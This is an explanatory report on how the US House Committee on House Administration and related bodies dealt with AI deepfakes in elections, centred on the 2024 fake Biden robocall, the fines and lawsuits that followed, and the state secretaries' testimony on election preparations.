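# The House Administration Committee on AI, Deepfakes and Elections

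## What does the Committee do, and when did AI in elections come before it?

The Committee on House Administration is a standing committee of the US House of Representatives that oversees federal elections and manages the House as a workplace, including its parking spaces. Around the 2024 elections, its members and witnesses discussed deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The best-known case came in January 2024, when voters in New Hampshire received a robocall (an automated phone call that plays a message to many people) that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. Members disagreed about whether anyone should write rules against this kind of deception and, if so, whether it should be Congress, federal agencies or the states.

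AI came up mostly in hearings on other matters and in letters, statements and a roundtable from the Democratic minority. A committee takes a position as a body when it votes, for example to send a bill to the House floor, so a question from one member or a press release from one party's staff does not commit anyone else.

### Jurisdiction and leadership

Congress created the Committee through the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946, which cut the number of House committees from 48 to 19. According to the Committee's *History And Jurisdiction*, it absorbed ten older committees, including three elections committees. One of its early actions was a bill to outlaw poll taxes in federal elections. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, it helped write the Help America Vote Act of 2002 (HAVA), which put more than $3 billion into voting equipment, poll worker training and election reform.

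House Rule X divides subjects among the committees. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Committee on House Administration* page lists that committee's subjects, including corrupt practices, contested elections, "Federal elections generally," and the raising, reporting and use of campaign contributions for House candidates. A deepfake of a candidate clearly falls within these subjects. The list omits telephones and broadcasting because Rule X gives communications to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, so a fake voice in a phone call is partly that committee's responsibility.

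The Committee had eight Republicans and four Democrats in the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), according to the roster in the Committee on House Administration's *American Confidence in Elections* (2024), the printed record of a June 2023 hearing. Republicans held a much larger share of seats on the Committee than in the House, where they had won 222 of 435. The majority party traditionally has this two-to-one advantage on the Committee, as Democrats did in the previous Congress. The four Democrats could not win a vote without the support of several Republicans.

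Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican and former corporate attorney, became chairman in 2023. The chairman decides which hearings to hold, chooses most of the witnesses and presides. Roll Call (2024) reported that under Steil the panel emphasized oversight of federal elections and held a series of hearings on them. Joseph Morelle of New York was the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. The ranking member gives an opening statement, questions witnesses and has a separate staff and website, but does not set the agenda.

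In his opening statement in June 2023, Steil spoke mainly about federal election grants. He said that some states had spent them badly and that the agency that hands them out could not fully account for them. In his own statement, Morelle asked for more money, backing President Biden's request for $5 billion over ten years, and worried that voters now had to sort fact from fiction as election disinformation grew. Neither mentioned AI in his spoken remarks.

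The Committee also has a Subcommittee on Elections. Its chair was Laurel Lee, a Republican and former Florida secretary of state. In most US states, the secretary of state is in charge of running elections. Lee still chaired the subcommittee in the Congress that began in 2025, with Terri Sewell of Alabama as the senior Democrat. The subcommittee's page, the Committee on House Administration's *Elections*, lists an initiative titled "The Elections Clause: States' Primary Constitutional Authority Over Elections," which is a reasonable summary of the Republican starting point.

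The November 2026 election will change who leads the Committee. Steil lost his seat to Mitchell Berman, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Mitchell Berman wins election to U.S. House* (2026). Democrats won at least 258 House seats, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026), and will take control of the chamber on January 3, 2027.

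Morelle is the likely next chairman. He won re-election, and a year earlier Bloomberg Tax's *Key Democrat Pushes for More Staff to Address Chevron Fallout* (2025) had described him as in line for the job if the House flipped. His promotion was not yet official at the start of December. On November 30, the Committee on House Administration Democrats' *119th Congress* page still called him the panel's top Democrat, and Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries' *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Statement Announcing House Democratic Task Force* (2026), dated December 3, mentioned incoming committee chairs without naming any.

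### Who runs American elections

In the United States, states write most of the election rules and counties and towns do most of the work, with no national office in charge. Christy McCormick, who chaired the Election Assistance Commission, told the Committee in June 2023 that elections involved more than 3,000 counties plus thousands of other localities, nearly a million poll workers, and over 209 million registered voters.

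Under the Constitution's Elections Clause, each state legislature sets the times, places and manner of congressional elections, but Congress may make or alter those rules by law. Congress's express power over presidential elections is narrower, since the Constitution lets each state legislature decide how the state appoints its electors.

Three federal agencies hold limited pieces of the system:

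- The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law. It has six seats, of which one party may hold at most three, and it needs four votes to make a rule or pursue a violation. An even party split stops it.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting and telephone calls.
- The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a creation of HAVA, gives states grants, guidance and voting-system standards. It does not run elections.

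Because these powers are split, who can act on a deepfake depends largely on its medium. The FCC handles cloned voices in phone calls. The FEC might handle a fabricated image in a candidate's paid advertisement, although its commissioners deadlocked in the summer of 2023 over whether they could regulate such ads. If somebody circulates a convincing notice with the wrong voting day, state and local election officials, and perhaps prosecutors, have to deal with it first. The EAC can advise those officials but cannot order anyone to take anything down. An anonymous video on social media, with no advertiser or broadcaster behind it, may not clearly fall under any of the three agencies.

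### What a hearing can and cannot do

A hearing puts testimony on the record. At the June 2023 session, the witnesses took an oath, and each summarized their written statement in about five minutes before members questioned them. Members can also send witnesses written questions afterwards, called questions for the record, which the Committee prints with the answers.

A hearing also lets the Committee press an agency, and an agency head who expects to be questioned in public about a problem has some reason to fix it first. In June 2023 the Committee held its first oversight hearing of the EAC since 2011, and all four commissioners appeared. Steil used it to raise a finding by Congress's auditors that the agency could not fully account for $400 million in grants from 2020.

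The Committee also uses hearings to prepare legislation. On April 27, 2023, it heard testimony on voluntary election tools for states, in a hearing cataloged as the Committee on House Administration's *American confidence in elections* (2024). The Committee's Republicans described the hearing as the first in a series leading up to the American Confidence in Elections (ACE) Act, their main elections bill. The witnesses included West Virginia's secretary of state and an EAC commissioner.

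A hearing cannot change the law, fine a caller, remove a video, or compel the FEC or FCC to adopt a rule. Any bill that comes out of it still has to pass the House and the Senate and then normally get the president's signature. Funding is handled by the Appropriations Committee, on which Morelle also sat.

The minority also cannot schedule official hearings, so Democrats on the Committee have held other events instead. Morelle invited leaders of the FEC and FCC to a discussion of AI and elections on September 11, 2024, according to the Committee on House Administration Democrats' *118th Congress* page. In the autumn of 2026, he and other Democrats hosted what they called shadow hearings on voting in Raleigh, Fairfax and Queens. Such events can attract serious speakers and some press, but they are party events, and Democrats cannot compel witnesses to attend.

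### The Committee's hearings, 2023–2026

At the June 2023 hearing, McCormick told members that new social media platforms and generative AI tools were making voter education harder. This was one sentence in a statement mostly about training materials, grants and threats to election workers.

The table lists the hearings from these years that come closest to the subject, including two about AI that did not concern elections.

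| Date | Title | Official subject |
|---|---|---|
| April 27, 2023 | *American Confidence in Elections: State Tools to Promote Voter Confidence* | Election tools for states |
| June 14, 2023 | *American Confidence in Elections: The Role of the Election Assistance Commission...* | Oversight of the EAC |
| September 2023 | Oversight hearing with the FEC | Oversight of the FEC |
| January 30, 2024 | *Artificial Intelligence (AI): Innovations within the Legislative Branch* | AI use inside Congress |
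| September 11, 2024 | *American Confidence in Elections: Looking Ahead to the 2024 General Election* | Preparations for November 2024 |
| April 8, 2025 | *Revisiting the 2024 Election with Secretaries of State* (Subcommittee on Elections) | Review of the 2024 election |
| February 10, 2026 | *Make Elections Great Again: How to Restore Trust and Integrity in Federal Elections* | Trust in federal elections |
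| April 16, 2026 | *Oversight with Secretaries of State: List Maintenance and Eligibility Verification* | Voter rolls and eligibility |
| May 20, 2026 | *Examining Best Practices for Strengthening Election Security* (Subcommittee on Elections) | Election security |
| June 25, 2026 | *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* | AI use at Congress's research service |

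None of these was about AI in elections, and the Committee appears not to have held a hearing devoted to it in this period. The Committee's *Hearings* page lists ten hearings between April and December 2025. Six dealt with elections, on matters such as voter lists, natural disasters and California's slow count, but none dealt with AI in elections. The titles of later hearings are similar, from *Make Elections Great Again* (2026) in February to *Election Observation* (2026) in July.

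The best evidence that the Committee held no full hearing on AI and elections in 2023 or 2024 comes from its Democrats. The Committee on House Administration Democrats' *Technology* page lists only two items: the September 2024 discussion with the FEC and FCC, and Morelle's opening remarks at the January 2024 hearing on AI in Congress. The Democrats organized their own event on AI and elections, so they would probably have advertised a full hearing on the subject if there had been one.

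The Committee's other work on AI is part of its second job, running the House. Its hearing *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) dealt with the use of AI in the legislative branch, though the Biden robocall, then only days old, also came up. Its hearing *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026) covered the use of AI by the analysts who write reports for members.

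### The Senate's hearing of September 2023

The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, whose jurisdiction also covers federal election and campaign finance law, held a hearing titled *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023) on September 27, 2023. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Deb Fischer of Nebraska was the senior Republican.

Klobuchar opened with cases that had already happened. Nearly 200,000 users had seen a fake video in which Senator Elizabeth Warren seemed to say that people from the opposing party should not be able to vote. A political ad had included an AI-generated image of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government infectious-disease official. Klobuchar had also asked ChatGPT for a tweet about lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the tweet it wrote sent voters to an address that did not exist. About four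 months before the New Hampshire robocall, she warned about services that could produce a recording sounding like President Biden. She proposed banning the most deceptive fakes, requiring disclaimers on other AI-generated ads, and giving the FEC explicit power if it lacked it.

Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, was calmer about the technology. He said AI amplified existing threats to democracy but was not in itself a threat. He recalled a paper leaflet from twenty or more years earlier that told residents of one neighborhood to vote on Tuesday or Wednesday depending on their last names. A deepfake or a well-written email could now spread the same lie much more convincingly. He also raised the "liar's dividend," which means that once people know fakes exist, they can dismiss a genuine video as fake. He thought a federal approach would help because the effects would be national.

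Fischer wanted Congress to go more slowly. She accepted that deceptive ads were a concern, but pointed out that AI could also help campaigns reach voters and help people check whether images and audio were authentic. Her main worry was the First Amendment, and she warned that rushed laws could stifle innovation. She introduced Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, and Ari Cohn, a free speech lawyer at the group TechFreedom. The other two witnesses were Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the FEC, and the civil rights leader Maya Wiley.

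The chambers differed partly because of who chaired the committees. Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans the House, and Klobuchar was already sponsoring legislation on deepfakes while Steil was building a case for the ACE Act. But party doesn't explain the whole difference. Klobuchar thanked Fischer and her staff for working with her on the hearing, and several Republican senators had joined her deepfake bill. A Republican chairman could have held a skeptical hearing on AI in elections, with witnesses like Chilson and Cohn, but Steil used the Committee's election hearings for other topics.

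## How did members respond to the fake Biden robocall?

The Committee as a body took no position on the robocall, but its two leaders responded individually. Joseph Morelle wrote to the US attorney general the day after the calls went out and asked for an investigation. Nine days after the calls, Bryan Steil mentioned them in one sentence of an opening statement as an example of AI's risks. The FCC, New Hampshire's attorney general and a group of voters took most of the legal action against the people responsible, mainly under laws older than voice cloning.

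### What happened in New Hampshire

On the evening of January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The speaker complained that Republicans were trying to draw Democrats and independents into their primary, and dismissed this as "a bunch of malarkey," using one of Biden's favorite words. The call's main message was "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," which falsely implied that voting in the primary would prevent people from voting in November.

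Biden was not on the New Hampshire primary ballot. According to CBS News, the Democratic National Committee had taken away the state's traditional early place in the calendar at his request. Local supporters were running a write-in campaign for him, and a call telling Democrats to stay home worked against them.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant who said he had worked on campaigns in 38 states, ordered the calls. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), based on company records, emails and an interview with Kramer, gives the sequence:

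- On Friday, January 19, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a robocalling company, for a Sunday night run of about 25,000 calls.
- On Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew AI tools, a street magician from New Orleans. The magician made the voice with software from the company ElevenLabs and sent back two versions a little over an hour later. Kramer's father paid him $150.
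- Over the weekend Kramer gave Voice Broadcasting the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters and a phone number to display as the caller ID.
- On Sunday, Voice Broadcasting started calling at about 6:15 p.m. It used the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership, and the carrier Lingo Telecom put a number of the calls onto the phone network. By 7:12 p.m. there had been 9,581 calls.

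The number of voters who heard the message is less certain. The 9,581 figure is for calls placed, including some to answering machines, while Kramer told investigators he had sent the message to 5,000 people. Lingo carried 3,978 of the calls, according to CyberScoop. The FCC did not estimate how many people stayed home because of the message, and it did not need to, since the law it applied requires only an intent to defraud or cause harm.

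Calls to the displayed number reached a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was treasurer of the group behind the write-in campaign. Kramer had found the number in the group's FEC filings, and he wanted a local one because people are more likely to answer local calls. The recording told listeners to call the number to be removed from the list. The first confused voter called the former chair at 6:17 p.m., and ten more calls had come in by about 8 p.m. One woman said she had received a call from President Biden and wanted her name removed. The former chair left dinner to deal with the calls and reported them to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

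That same Monday, Kramer texted the magician a link to a news story and the message "shhhhhhh." The magician went public on February 23, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later, saying he had wanted to show the need for rules on AI. He was also working for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden in the primary, but said the Phillips campaign had not known about the calls. When Morelle and Steil first spoke about the robocall, the public did not know who had made it.

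### Morelle's letter to the attorney general

Morelle (2024) wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland on January 22, the day before the primary, and asked the Justice Department to "begin investigating this matter immediately." He sent a copy to the US attorney for New Hampshire. He relied on the state's early judgment that the calls looked like an unlawful attempt to disrupt the primary and suppress votes. He wanted the department to hold the callers accountable and thought a forceful federal response would deter others.

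Morelle offered much less from Congress. He wrote that he looked forward to working with the department on "meaningful and well-defined standards" if Congress could make it easier for law enforcement to detect and prevent such attacks. He did not name a bill or identify a gap in the law, which is understandable because he wrote within a day of the event, when nobody knew whether existing law would be enough. He signed as ranking member, which made the letter newsworthy but gave him no power to force an answer.

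Garland does not appear to have replied publicly to Morelle's letter. Axios' *Top House Democrat seeks DOJ probe of AI-generated Biden robocalls* reported that the Justice Department did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The FCC later listed the department among the bodies it had coordinated with in its own investigation, but it is unclear whether Morelle's letter contributed to the department's involvement.

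### The hearing of January 30, 2024

Eight days after the letter, the full Committee held its hearing on AI inside Congress. The timing was a coincidence, since Steil had announced the hearing in a *Full Committee Hearing Notice* (2024) on January 3, 18 days before the robocall.

The witnesses came from the Library of Congress, the Government Publishing Office, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditors) and the office of the House's chief administrative officer. They could explain how to search old copyright records or draft a press release with ChatGPT. None came from an election office, so none could describe handling a fake call two days before a vote.

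Steil mentioned the robocall near the start of his remarks, which the Committee on House Administration published in full. He said that new technology brings "risks and rewards" and that AI had recently been used to mimic Biden's voice in an election robocall. His next sentence was about AI helping research and reducing government paperwork. He then said Congress should manage the risks while "leaning into the rewards," and spent the rest of the statement on AI in the legislative branch. He did not mention the voters who had received the call or say whether anyone should make new rules.

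Morelle also talked mostly about Congress, and was enthusiastic about much of what its agencies were doing with AI. But he described the robocall as an attempt "to confuse and disenfranchise New Hampshire voters," according to the Committee on House Administration Democrats' *Ranking Member Morelle Opening Remarks at Hearing on AI* (2024). He spoke of a "grave threat" to elections and said he had asked the attorney general to investigate. He then turned to deepfake pornography, which he said made up 96% of deepfakes online, and promoted his bipartisan bill to make it a federal crime. Although he gave the stronger warning, he proposed no legislation on elections.

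The contrast between Steil and Morelle is easy to overstate. Steil was opening a hearing about office technology and kept to the subject, and Morelle thanked him and his staff for making the work bipartisan. Roll Call's *Lawmakers wrestle with congressional use of AI amid rising risk of deepfakes* noted simply that both leaders had brought up the call. Still, only Morelle treated it as something that required the government to act. The majority's summary of the hearing, also from the Committee on House Administration, lists three takeaways, none of them about elections: copyright records, a framework for managing AI risks, and the use of ChatGPT for first drafts.

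### The FCC ruling of February 8, 2024

The FCC acted faster than Congress could have because it did not need a new law. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice." On February 8, 2024, the FCC issued a declaratory ruling, which explains what existing law means, and confirmed that "artificial" includes voices generated by current AI. In a statement that Telecompetitor reprinted, the agency said voice cloning in common robocall scams is illegal unless the person called has given prior express consent or an exemption applies.

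Morelle welcomed the FCC's ruling the same day. In *Ranking Member Morelle on FCC Decision to Outlaw AI-Robocalls* (Committee on House Administration Democrats, 2024), he said, "I am pleased to see action taken," and promised to keep working to protect access to the ballot. He did not call for further legislation. The release's title overstates the ruling, which still allows a campaign to use a cloned voice to call people who have agreed to such calls.

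The ruling is about consent, and the truth of the message doesn't come into it. An honest AI call to a cellphone without permission can be illegal, while a dishonest one with permission has to be dealt with under some other law. The ruling also does not reach a human impersonator speaking live, or a fake video on social media. (The FCC proposed separate disclosure standards for AI in radio and television political ads.)

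The ruling probably made little difference to whether the Biden call was legal, because Kramer's message was a recording and the 1991 law already covered prerecorded voices, whether a person or a machine produced them. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold live conversations. Nothing in those calls is prerecorded, so a caller might otherwise have argued that the law did not apply.

The FCC may now loosen the restriction for political callers. In 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked for a waiver to use artificial or prerecorded voices in cellphone calls without prior consent. Callers would have to let people opt out and could call each person no more than three times in 30 days (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). The group argues that the current rules are outdated and dampen free speech, and that unsolicited automated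 calls to landlines are already legal.

Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation." Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Swenson that a waiver could weaken a major deterrent, though some laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply. The request was still pending on October 20, 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), and the FCC does not appear to have ruled since.

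### Fines, a trial and a lawsuit

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, with Commissioner Nathan Simington dissenting. The agency checked a sample of 3,000 calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled it because it judged the conduct intentional, egregious and harmful.

The FCC fined Kramer for the false phone number. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids transmitting misleading caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC treated the fake Biden voice as evidence of Kramer's intent and as a reason for a higher penalty, but it would have needed a different law to fine him if he had displayed his own number.

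Lingo faced a proposed $2 million fine over caller-ID authentication, the system carriers use to vouch for the numbers their calls display. It settled for $1 million in August 2024 and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

New Hampshire tried to punish the deception itself. In May 2024 the state indicted Kramer on charges of felony voter suppression and misdemeanor impersonation of a candidate, which could have brought decades in prison. At trial Kramer said he had meant the robocall as a wake-up call about AI, "my one good deed this year." His lawyers tried to direct the jurors' anger at the Democratic National Committee for its treatment of New Hampshire. In June 2025 the jury acquitted him on all charges, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Jurors don't give reasons with their verdict, so it is hard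 to know whether they believed Kramer's story, shared the resentment about the primary, or thought the facts did not fit the statutes. The acquittal doesn't mean that such calls are legal in New Hampshire, but it will probably make prosecutors more cautious about similar cases.

Kramer's opponents did better in civil court. The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters sued Kramer and the three companies in March 2024. They relied on the Voting Rights Act, the 1991 telephone law and state election law, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025). Two of the companies asked the court to dismiss the case, but it refused in March 2025, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Free Speech For People. All three companies eventually settled.

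Kramer never answered the suit, so in November 2025 the judge entered a default judgment and ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of the three voters. All three had realized that the voice was not Biden's and had voted anyway. They could still win because the Voting Rights Act also prohibits attempts to intimidate, threaten or coerce voters. A default judgment is a weak precedent because nobody argued the other side. The refusal to dismiss the case is more useful to future plaintiffs because the companies had argued for dismissal.

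Existing law therefore reached Kramer and all three companies, though often indirectly, and the charge closest to the harm failed. Enforcement was also slow. The calls were over in about an hour, but the FCC did not send Lingo its cease-and-desist letter until February 6, two weeks after the primary. Kramer was also unusually easy to pursue because he left emails and payment records, used American companies and then confessed. A more careful caller working from abroad would be much harder to punish under any of these laws.

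Kramer said he would not pay the voters' $22,500 and had also refused to pay the FCC, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system for fining telecommunications companies, according to Birle (2026), in *Supreme Court upholds FCC's ability to penalize AT&T and Verizon*. The ruling strengthens the agency's power to impose fines, but the fines must still be collected. When someone does not pay, the FCC can refer the case to the Justice Department, which Morelle had asked to step in before the primary.

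## What did election officials tell the Committee about AI?

Election officials told the Committee very little about AI. Its best opportunity to ask came on September 11, 2024, when six secretaries of state testified 55 days before the general election. Only Adrian Fontes of Arizona spoke about AI. He had run emergency drills using deepfakes, including one of himself, and had set up a committee of experts to advise on AI. No member asked him about either. Members and witnesses spent most of the morning on voter confidence. The two parties understood that issue so differently that AI was relevant mainly to the Democrats' view of it.

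### The hearing of September 11, 2024

The witnesses were three Republicans (Cord Byrd of Florida, Frank LaRose of Ohio and Mac Warner of West Virginia) and three Democrats (Maggie Toulouse Oliver of New Mexico, Jocelyn Benson of Michigan and Fontes). Steil wanted to review the states' preparations. His opening statement covered noncitizens on voter rolls, emergency plans, election observers and foreign money in campaigns, but not AI.

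According to the printed record from the Committee on House Administration, Morelle said the country had "only just begun to see the danger" from the malign use of AI. He cited the fake Biden robocall and a Republican candidate for Congress in Michigan who had used AI-generated audio in which Martin Luther King Jr. seemed to endorse him.

For an election official, the robocall is much more serious than the King audio, because it imitated a living president and misled people about voting itself. King died in 1968, so few listeners could have thought he had endorsed anyone in 2024. The objection to the King audio is mostly that the candidate used a dead man's voice and moral authority.

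Morelle then discussed Russia. The Justice Department had just charged two employees of the state broadcaster RT and seized more than 30 web domains. He did not say that these operations had used AI.

Ten members questioned the witnesses, and none returned to AI. Morelle asked about voter registration, slow ballot counts and New Mexico's voting law. He was holding a separate discussion of AI that afternoon, which may be why he didn't ask the witnesses about it. Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat, asked whether states could fill House seats within 49 days of a mass-casualty event. The Republicans asked mainly about photo ID, noncitizens, mail ballots and President Biden's order on voter registration.

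Byrd, LaRose, Toulouse Oliver and Benson also left AI out of their written statements. Benson's omission is the most surprising, because six months earlier she had told the Senate Rules Committee that misinformation was the biggest threat to election security and had brought up AI as new in the 2024 cycle (Benson 2024, *Testimony of Jocelyn Benson, Michigan Secretary of State*). Michigan was also where the King audio had appeared.

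### Arizona's deepfake exercises

In a tabletop exercise, organizers describe an emergency as it unfolds and participants work out what they would do. *Statement of Adrian Fontes* (Fontes, 2024) describes six of these exercises in different parts of Arizona. Fontes's office organized them with partners including the FBI, the EAC and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Participants included election directors, voter registration staff, county supervisors, IT and finance staff, police and vendors.

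Partway through each exercise, the organizers introduced new problems they called "injects." Some were deepfakes or altered audio in which an election administrator seemed to give workers or voters the wrong time, place or method of voting. One featured an "AI-Fontes" that Fontes said was almost impossible to tell from the real one until it began speaking French and Chinese, which he does not speak.

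In *Artificial Intelligence and Elections*, Liz Howard of the Brennan Center for Justice, a voting rights and legal policy group, explained to California legislators how a foreign adversary could fake a video of an official. The adversary could gather public footage of the official and use it to train an AI system, which could then produce a video of the official giving false voting instructions. The adversary could aim the video at members of one party or ethnic group. Howard used another AI version of Fontes as an example.

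An attacker doesn't need to speak the audience's language. Democracy Docket's *AI's Impact on Elections* describes a PBS interview with Fontes that included a deepfake, made with his permission, of him explaining this point in fluent German. Arizona publishes its guide to ballot measures in Spanish as well as English, so a fake Fontes speaking Spanish could do more harm there than one speaking German.

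Fontes had already told the Senate Rules Committee that a foreign deepfake of a secretary of state was a concern "keeping me up at night." Arizona also had a particular reason to train people because 80% of its counties had lost at least one of their two top election officials between 2020 and 2023. A new county employee may not know which instructions the state normally sends, or whom to call about a strange one.

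Fontes's office ran further exercises just for the police. Officers rarely deal with elections and try to avoid seeming political, so they may hesitate when a dispute breaks out at a polling place. The office also gave police departments a pocket guide to Arizona election law that officers could carry on patrol.

In another exercise, reporters played election officials. They had to run a simulated election on a limited budget while handling cyber, physical and logistical problems, with local officials advising them. The organizers, who worked with the Brennan Center and the Elections Group, encouraged the reporters to check where information came from. This seems useful, since a reporter who calls the election office first could help stop a fake announcement instead of repeating it to a much larger audience.

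It is hard to know how well the training worked, because Fontes did not say how many participants believed the fakes or whether people did better afterward. The AI-Fontes shows that somebody could make a convincing fake of a state official in 2024, but not how a county office would have handled one on election day. The advice he reported was mostly ordinary security practice, such as multi-factor authentication (requiring more than a password to log in) and secure communications. That is probably the right emphasis, because a clerk who receives an odd order in Fontes's voice can check it by calling his office on a known number, without having to recognize a deepfake.

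Other states prepared in similar ways without mentioning AI. LaRose's office held "Ready for November" workshops around Ohio, with tabletop exercises and training in how to answer false information. Toulouse Oliver's office ran a web page correcting common rumors, modeled on one by CISA. Either could help against a deepfake. But Warner accused federal agencies of holding "worthless briefings" and out-of-date tabletop exercises to draw attention away from illegally cast ballots.

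### Arizona's advisory committee

Fontes had also created an Artificial Intelligence and Election Security Advisory Committee, which he called the first of its kind in the country. It included people from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, along with other experts, and met monthly to advise his office on using AI to protect elections and preparing for AI-related disruption. Fontes wrote that only 7% of election officials nationwide used AI, for tasks such as social media posts and translation, but that demand for guidance was growing.

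He also wanted the committee to work on standards for labeling synthetic content, including certified digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that the sender adds to a file using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from that sender and hasn't been changed since. An election office could use signatures to prove that a video was its own. Signatures do much less against a forger who leaves them off, unless voters learn to distrust unsigned videos. They would not have helped people who heard the Biden recording over the phone, because those people had no file to check.

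The committee was also supposed to encourage innovation and competition in Arizona's technology industry. This goal is in some tension with protecting elections, particularly when AI companies have people on the committee. But those companies know what their tools can do, and a state election office would struggle to hire people with the same expertise.

Its report was due in early 2025, too late for the 2024 election, so the exercises were the more important of the two measures that year.

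Fontes also urged Congress to pass Morelle's bill requiring political ads to disclose the use of generative AI. The bill would have done little about the fakes in his exercises, because a foreign agent impersonating an election official would not comply with a disclosure rule.

### The two meanings of "voter confidence"

Everyone at the hearing wanted voters to have more confidence in elections, but the parties disagreed about what was damaging it. LaRose said afterwards that he and the Democratic secretaries were "speaking two different languages," according to the Washington Examiner's *Republicans grill state officials on election integrity as 2020 fraud claims persist* (2024).

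Republicans mostly argued that people trust elections when they can see safeguards against ineligible votes. Steil said more confidence would lead to greater participation. He asked Toulouse Oliver whether photo ID would increase confidence. She did not believe so and said it was not "a magic bullet." She later explained that New Mexico lets voters confirm their identity in several ways. Steil then asked LaRose, who said photo ID increased confidence "100 percent" and was popular in both parties. LaRose also agreed when Steil compared voting to boarding an airplane or buying beer. None of them cited evidence on whether ID laws make voters more confident.

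LaRose, a Republican, said Ohio had found nearly 600 noncitizens on its rolls in the past year, and that 135 of them had voted. Ohio had nearly 8 million registered voters, according to Roll Call's *State officials paint differing pictures of election challenges in fiery House hearing*, so the noncitizens accounted for about one registration in 13,000. LaRose agreed that the problem was rare but said "we keep it rare by enforcing the law." In his written statement (Ohio Secretary of State, 2024), he also complained that the Department of Homeland Security had not given him access to federal citizenship records he had asked for. He wanted Congress to finish passing the SAVE Act, the Republican bill requiring proof of citizenship to register for federal elections.

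Florida Secretary of State Cord Byrd, who had already discussed voter rolls with the Committee that May, pointed out that 537 votes decided Florida in the 2000 presidential election. *Written Testimony of Florida Secretary of State Cord Byrd* (Byrd, 2024) reports that Florida had removed or made inactive one million voters since 2022. Byrd also stressed openness, noting that candidates and parties in Florida can review the signatures on mail ballots and object to them.

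Barry Loudermilk, a Georgia Republican, said people had to have confidence in elections "whether it is perception or reality." His argument has some merit, because a safeguard can reassure voters even when it prevents very little fraud. But perceptions also depend on what politicians tell people. Loudermilk said there was fraud in every election, and Fontes objected that nobody had ever proved it. If voters hear often enough that every election has fraud, new safeguards may not reassure them for long.

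The Democrats blamed false claims about elections. Toulouse Oliver described a vicious cycle in which such claims lower confidence and lead to threats, political violence, burdensome records requests and legal costs. As evidence, Toulouse Oliver (2024) summarized a University of New Mexico study in *Statement Before the U.S. House of Representatives Committee on House Administration*. More than 70% of New Mexico voters thought a person's vote could be found out without their consent. Among voters who thought their ballot privacy was not well protected, 21% were very or somewhat confident, compared with 72% of those who thought it was.

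That is a large gap, but it doesn't prove that misunderstanding privacy causes distrust, because people who already distrust elections may also assume that their ballots are not private. The study also found that about 36% of New Mexico voters believed noncitizens voted at least some of the time.

Toulouse Oliver argued that noncitizen voting was very rare, citing a count by the conservative Heritage Foundation of only 24 cases nationwide between 2003 and 2023. LaRose's figure of 135 cases in Ohio alone suggests that this count is far from complete. But his figure is not a count of convictions, and his written statement calls the violations he referred to the authorities "potential." Even if every Ohio case was genuine, noncitizens were a tiny share of the state's voters.

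Fontes argued that citizenship checks had done much more harm. Arizona voters approved a proof-of-citizenship requirement in 2004. When Fontes later became recorder of Maricopa County, his office found 94,000 rejected registration forms, many of them duplicates, and concluded that the state had denied 47,000 eligible citizens the right to vote. One person had missed 17 elections. The Republicans at the hearing did not dispute these numbers, which are much larger than any they offered on illegal voting.

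Benson described how false claims had affected election officials. People had stood outside her home shouting through a megaphone that she was a murderer while she was inside with her four-year-old son. Warner accused federal agencies of overplaying such threats. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity, disinformation dominates hearing on elections* (2024) reported that the Justice Department had charged 20 people that year with threatening election officials. Greg Murphy, a North Carolina Republican, said he was sorry about the threats and blamed social media. He then accused the Biden administration of registering voters only for Democrats and seeking one-party rule.

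Democrats also linked confidence in elections to funding. Congress had given states $55 million in election security grants for the 2024 fiscal year, and House Republican appropriators had proposed nothing for the next one. Fontes noted that the federal government had declared elections critical infrastructure in 2017 without providing steady funding, and he challenged members to treat highways and dams the same way. Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma had objected that states were not spending the federal money they already had.

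The six secretaries had more in common than their arguments suggested. All of them agreed that noncitizens should not vote. Benson reported in her written statement to the House that Michigan had canceled more than 800,000 registrations since 2019, including those of 532,513 people who had died. Warner was very worried about disinformation, but he blamed federal officials for it. He devoted much of his testimony to a 2020 letter in which 51 former intelligence officials suggested that Russia might be behind the story of Hunter Biden's laptop. Two weeks later, in a letter included in the West Virginia Secretary of State's *Secretary Warner seeks Congressional Investigation on Election Interference*, he told a senator that some people had stopped voting because nobody had fixed the problems of 2020.

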